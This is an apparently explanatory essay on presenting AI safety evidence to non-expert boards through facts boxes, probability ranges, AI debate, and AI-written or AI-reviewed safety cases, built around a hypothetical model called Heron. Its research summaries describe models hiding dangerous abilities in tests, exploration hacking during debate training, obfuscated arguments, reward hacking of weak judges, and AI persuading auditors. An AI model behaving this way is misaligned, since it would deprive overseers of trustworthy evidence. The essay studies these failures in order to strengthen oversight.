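A director can now ask whether 1 in 200 would be acceptable, and who the six experts were. Naming the harm matters as much as giving the number. Budescu and colleagues warn that readers may disagree about a forecast because it describes the event vaguely, as with the IPCC's "large abrupt transition" of an ocean current. People could also agree on the chance of a "catastrophe" while imagining very different disasters.

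Developers could not use the IPCC's scale unchanged, because nearly all the important differences in the risk of catastrophic harm are below 1 per cent, and the scale puts everything below 1 per cent in its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely". That category would include both Larkfield's whole range and a risk of one in ten million.

### A facts box for a model

Larkfield could also make a one-page box for Heron. This one covers a single setting, software work through the chat service, and again uses invented results:

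| | Without Heron | With Heron | Can Larkfield fill this in honestly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers who finished a set task within an hour | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | Yes, from a randomised trial |
| Students who broke into a copy of a hospital network | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Yes, but the test could easily miss a doubling |
| False reports about impossible tasks | Not tested | 33 of 200 | Yes, with a note that another 23 tasks crashed |
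| Chance that somebody gets round the safeguards within six months | Does not apply | 30–60% | Only as a forecast, which people can check later |
| Hospitals that attackers shut down in a year | A rough count from past years | Not known | No, because nobody can count attacks that have not happened |
| Chance that Heron hides a dangerous ability in tests | Does not apply | Not known | No, because nobody has an accepted way to measure it |

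The "Without Heron" column is important because it gives readers a baseline, as the equivalent column does for drugs. "Three of 20 students broke in" is less alarming when readers can see that two of 20 did so with a search engine. But the column is hard to fill in when a danger comes from the model itself, since a hospital without Heron faces no risk that Heron will deceive its testers.

Larkfield can't complete the rows that matter most. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) finds a similar pattern in published research. For each of five types of safety claim, it lists the material an outsider would need to evaluate the claim and what developers typically leave undisclosed. It concludes that reproducibility failures are concentrated where the consequences are greatest.

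An empty cell could mean that nobody knows the answer or that the company is withholding it. Larkfield should print "not known" or "withheld", because some readers will take a blank to mean that there is no risk. A regulator should also choose the rows before Larkfield runs its tests. The FDA adviser asked what goes in the box, and Larkfield could otherwise include only the results that turned out well.

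### Tests of AI cards and labels

Researchers have begun to test short summaries of AI systems on lay readers. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a one-page card about the risks and benefits of an AI use against a full report. The 235 participants included 105 members of the public. People worked faster and better with the card, although some found it too simple. The paper also cites an earlier study of model cards, short documents that describe an AI model, in which non-experts found longer versions harder to understand.

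These results support using short documents for people who have a task to finish. They don't show that readers would notice poor evidence behind the card, and a one-page summary may make a weak assessment look as tidy as a strong one.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) tested labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels, which grade products such as fridges. It concludes that the labels can help people without technical knowledge and nudge them towards more sustainable choices, but recommends developing interactive reports suited to each user's needs. An energy label works because engineers can measure how much electricity a fridge uses. Nobody can yet measure in the same way whether a model would resist human control, so a green "A" for safety would hide the most important uncertainty. A more honest label could grade something simple, such as whether an outside team had repeated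 the tests.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (November 2026) describes an experiment on people who use chatbots for health questions. Participants in four of the groups read cards about particular risks, and in some groups other cards first explained the mechanism behind each risk. The study concerns people's trust and their confidence in their decisions, and all participants considered the same five kinds of health task, from medical questions to emotional companionship. Explaining why a chatbot makes a certain kind of mistake seems more useful than the usual one-line warning. But a fall in trust is an improvement only where people had trusted the chatbot too much, so the best test would include both tasks that chatbots do well and tasks they do badly.

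None of these studies appears to have given lay readers strong and weak versions of the same safety evidence. The drug trials are still the better guide to whether a summary improves decisions, although choosing a heartburn drug is much easier than judging a safety case.

### Whether numbers claim too much

Many scientists avoid numbers because they worry that figures overstate what is known. Dr Brewer, an FDA adviser, made this case at a 2011 meeting. He supported giving numbers when researchers could be confident in them. But when studies conflict or a trial used the wrong doses, he thought a sentence or two about each study would help patients more than a list of figures without context. He admitted that he did not know where to draw the line between these cases.

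The philosopher Corey Dethier argues in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (2023) that the panel calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. On his account, a likelihood expresses only how well the evidence fits a hypothesis according to some method, so a reader who treats it as betting odds reads too much into it. Larkfield would encourage the same mistake if it printed a limit calculated from 300 test runs next to its staff's guess about hidden abilities, as though both were the same sort of number.

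Replacing the numbers with words solves neither problem. Readers still form their own idea of the probability, and in the climate experiments those ideas varied widely. Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers often disagree more about what a word means than scientists do about the probability itself. Vague words also protect the writer, since nobody can later show that "very low" was wrong.

A range shows uncertainty that a single figure leaves out, and readers notice how wide it is. In the 2009 experiment, some people saw the official range for "very likely", which is 10 percentage points wide, and others saw one only 5 points wide. People in the first group typically thought the lowest and highest probabilities the writers could mean were 23 points apart, compared with 11 in the second group. Budescu and colleagues therefore recommend matching the width of each range to the quality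 of the evidence. They also want writers to explain the source of the uncertainty, such as too little data or a poorly understood process, and whether more research could reduce it.

Developers can also rate the evidence separately from the risk. The IPCC often adds a confidence level, such as "medium confidence", to a likelihood. Few lay readers will know the difference between the two scales, so a plain sentence is probably better. The 2011 drug trial suggests readers use such sentences. Beside each figure, Larkfield could write "measured in 200 tasks", "forecast by six experts" or "a guess, because no test exists".

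For some dangers, an honest range will be very wide. Larkfield's experts might put the chance that Heron hides a dangerous ability anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. A board would learn little from the middle of that range, but it could see that a 1 in 5 chance was unacceptable and, before voting on the release, ask which test would lower that upper estimate.

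## Debates between AI systems before non-expert judges

A director who reads a facts box still has to trust whoever filled it in. If she asked an AI system to explain the whole safety file, she would have no way to check the explanation. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who could not settle it alone decides which answer is right.

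Researchers proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI. If a system earns its reward by convincing the judge, and its opponent exposes every false claim, it should learn to tell the truth. This works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Later experiments tested debate on people who lack the information or skill to answer a question themselves. Most readers of safety cases are in the same position, but none of the experiments was about a safety case.

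### One adviser or two

Suppose two AI systems debate whether Larkfield's tests show that Heron cannot break into a hospital network by itself. One argues that they do, because Heron failed fifty times. The other quotes the line in the test logs where an attempt was cut off after an hour. The first might reply that the chat service also cuts off every task after an hour, and the second could check whether that is true. The director only has to confirm that the quotation is genuine and decide whether it matters, so she doesn't have to read the logs herself.

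Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask questions. They generally give the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed everything would be right only half the time. This makes consultancy fairly easy to beat, and a judge would do better with an adviser who tried to be honest. But a company that wants to sell Heron will probably argue that Heron is safe whether or not it is.

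### Experiments with a hidden story

Early trials with one or two rounds of debate did not help judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first success, which came from longer debates between people. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judges could not read, but debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates, compared with 74 per cent of sessions with a single adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter.

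Judges answered with probabilities, and a formula scored them:

score = log<sub>2</sub>(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who assigns a 90 per cent probability to the right answer loses 0.15 points, compared with 1 point at 50 per cent and 3.3 points at 10 per cent. Someone who is 70 per cent sure gets the best average score by saying 70 per cent. A regulator could score its reviewers this way on any question that later gets a clear answer.

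In debates between humans, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46 per cent of the cases that judges got wrong. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, 52 per cent of their errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. Greater skill should therefore help debaters miss less but help advisers obscure more. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser.

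In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters argued about the same kind of story. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent with a single adviser and 88 per cent with a debate. AI judges scored 48, 54 and 76 per cent in the same conditions. AI judges became more accurate as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate as they made the single adviser more persuasive.

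Human judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript. The judges' confidence was informative, since those who were at least 75 per cent sure after reading a debate were right 94 per cent of the time. But Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Larkfield's files could also supply quotations, but neither debater could quote a test that Larkfield had left out of the files.

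In these experiments, the debaters' main advantage was that they had read the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The judges, all AI models, did better with debate than with a single adviser in every type of task. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. In other tasks it helped a little or not at all.

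Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Its choice was right for 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type. Judges were just as convinced when its choice was wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also some of the right ones. Debate may therefore help a director find the important lines in a 186-page report without making her much better at judging a statistical argument.

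### Disputed facts and newer models

People are more likely to have strong opinions about AI than about an obscure science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o debated the claims, citing sources, before 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The judges' accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent after a debate, by about the same amount in both groups. After they heard from a single adviser instead, it slipped from 61 to 60 per cent.

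People were also poor at judging whether the single adviser was right. When it argued against their first answer, they changed their minds 75 per cent of the time if it was right and 51 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)<sup>2</sup>

The score is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence in their answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The score was 0.335 after people heard a single adviser and 0.231 after they read a debate. Always stating 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25, which is better than people did after hearing one adviser and only slightly worse than they did after reading a debate.

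A harder test followed in October 2026. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters had no hidden text, only more knowledge and skill than the judges. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Here are the results for human judges in all four experiments:

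| Experiment | Subject | Right without help | Right after a single adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Stories the judge could not read | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judge could not read | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known technologies | 41% (debate group), 51% (adviser group) | 49% | 58% |

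The debate group in the last row improved by 16 points to 58 per cent, which is not much better than tossing a coin. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, the final nine-point gap between debate and a single adviser could also be due to chance. Disputes about AI safety probably resemble this experiment more than the experiments about stories, because a quotation can rarely settle them.

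The debates still made judges more accurate, whereas opposing experts had mostly made mock jurors more distrustful. One likely reason is that the debate judges knew exactly one of two answers was right. A director can't assume this, because Heron could be dangerous in a way neither debater mentions.

Groups did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further, but discussion did help in one mock-jury experiment, so a board could have its members write down their votes before talking.

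### Conditions for debate to favour the truth

The UK's AI Security Institute has set out what would have to hold before anyone could rely on debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the imagined system does research inside an AI company, and the company has trained it through debate. The safety case would make four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
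2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the system, because training continues.
4. The company can tolerate that many mistakes.

The researchers do not think anybody could yet make a strong argument of this kind. Among other things, both debaters would have to use their best arguments. A system might avoid a good counterargument during training so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. If Larkfield used two copies of Heron as debaters, both might leave out the same danger. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the opponent soon wins far more often, the frozen debater was probably not using its best arguments.

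The debaters must also be able to find each other's mistakes. An "obfuscated argument" contains a flaw that neither side can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of a system that falsely claims a certain 600-digit number is prime. The system splits the claim into two statements: the number has no factor between 2 and some figure X, and none between X and the number's square root. The opponent can quickly prove that the number is not prime, so at least one of the statements must be false. But to show which one, the opponent would have to find a factor, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time for a well-chosen number of this size.

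In that example, the opponent could win by presenting its own proof. In a dispute about Heron, it might have none, and the judge would hear one side claim that every step is sound and the other claim that one must be wrong. If one of 100 steps is false and nobody knows which, the judge has to check 95 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If ten are false, checking 25 gives about the same chance of finding at least one. Debate is therefore more trustworthy when an argument is short, or when it would fail only if many steps were wrong.

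In prover-estimator debate, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The second system does not have to identify which claim is false. The rewards are meant to stop a system from winning with obfuscated arguments. However, the method gives an answer only if small changes in those probabilities would not change the result. Long safety cases may not meet this condition. With fifty independent claims, lowering the probability of each from 99.3 to 98 per cent cuts the chance that all are true from about 70 to 36 per cent.

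Debate also requires judges to reward correct answers reliably enough, and their errors may not be random. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which judges' biases gave one debater an advantage. About 62 per cent of the judges sided with that debater, and few noticed any bias. Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in a debater's story sided with the favoured debater only a quarter of the time. There were just eight of these judges, but looking for contradictions is still sensible advice for a director.

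Buhl and colleagues restrict their sketch to a setting where a few mistakes do little damage. If a system answers 10,000 research questions and gets 1 per cent wrong, the company can tolerate the hundred errors and keep retraining the system. A board that decides whether to release Heron makes one large decision, and a low average error rate would not limit the damage if that decision were wrong.

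### How well AI persuades

In a debate, each persuasive AI system faces another, but officials who read a safety argument drafted by an AI system may hear only one side. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much one side can change people's opinions, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

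AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8 points, even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. In the fourth experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied.

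Larkfield could unintentionally get a misleading safety case this way. Suppose it has an AI system write ten drafts and keeps the one its managers find most convincing. Khan and colleagues used a similar method to make their single advisers more persuasive, and judges became less accurate as a result. The chosen draft might simply be the one with the most claims. The danger is greater if Heron writes its own safety case, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could use persuasion on their auditors.

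Officials may be harder to persuade than paid volunteers chatting about politics, and a document cannot answer their objections as a chatbot can. Most of the persuasive effect also faded, from 13 points to 2 after five to ten months, but that would not protect a board that votes the same afternoon.

A regulator could limit the length of a safety case and require every claim to point to a passage in the test records. A length limit also mattered in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but only when the researchers limited its replies to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer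 replies and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was correct. The limit has a drawback, because some real faults take more than 150 words to explain.

### Safety cases that AI writes and reviews

AI-written safety cases may also be weakest in the links between their claims and evidence, which lay readers find hardest to check. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared cases written by GPT-4o with human-written cases for the same products. GPT-4o's cases included counterparts to 75 to 99 per cent of the claims and pieces of evidence in the human-written cases, though often in very different words. The links matched much less well, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 in two collections, where 1 would be a perfect match.

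The comparison used only seven human cases, and a link that differs from the human one is not always wrong. GPT-4o is also an old model now. But if Larkfield's draft listed the right tests and attached one to a claim that the test did not support, the diagram would still look complete and tidy to a director.

An AI reviewer might catch a mistake in a safety case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to instruct four language models to review safety cases and similar arguments drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. The cases came from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they also made things up or gave advice too general to be useful, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

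Today's models would probably do better. But Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review can be coherent and informative while missing the most serious fault. A regulator would learn more by testing whether the models find planted faults, a test it could also give to human evaluators.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model proposed a solution and also acted as critic, and the weaker one judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was only about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did much less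 checking of its own when there was a critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit.

A director could easily make the same mistake as those two judges and treat the critic's opinion as a reason not to examine the evidence herself. As with Claude's review of Anthropic's August report, she gains most when the critic points to something she can check, such as the line in the logs about the one-hour limit.

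A critic's approval is even weaker evidence if the developer controls the critic. Suppose a critic approves 70 per cent of sound safety cases and 20 per cent of unsound ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 in favour of soundness. Now suppose Larkfield runs the critic five times and shows the board only the most favourable review. If the runs are independent, a sound case will almost always get at least one approval, but so will 67 per cent of unsound ones (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). The ratio falls to about 1.5, but the board sees one favourable review whether the critic ran once or five times.

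Using several copies of the same critic may not help either. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss debates they had read. When all the judges were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. When the panel combined different models, they gave up wrong answers more often.

A regulator could choose the critics itself, from more than one company, and give them Larkfield's full records. The board would receive every review, including the unfavourable ones, and each objection would cite a line in the records. The directors could then look up that line or ask Larkfield's engineers about it.
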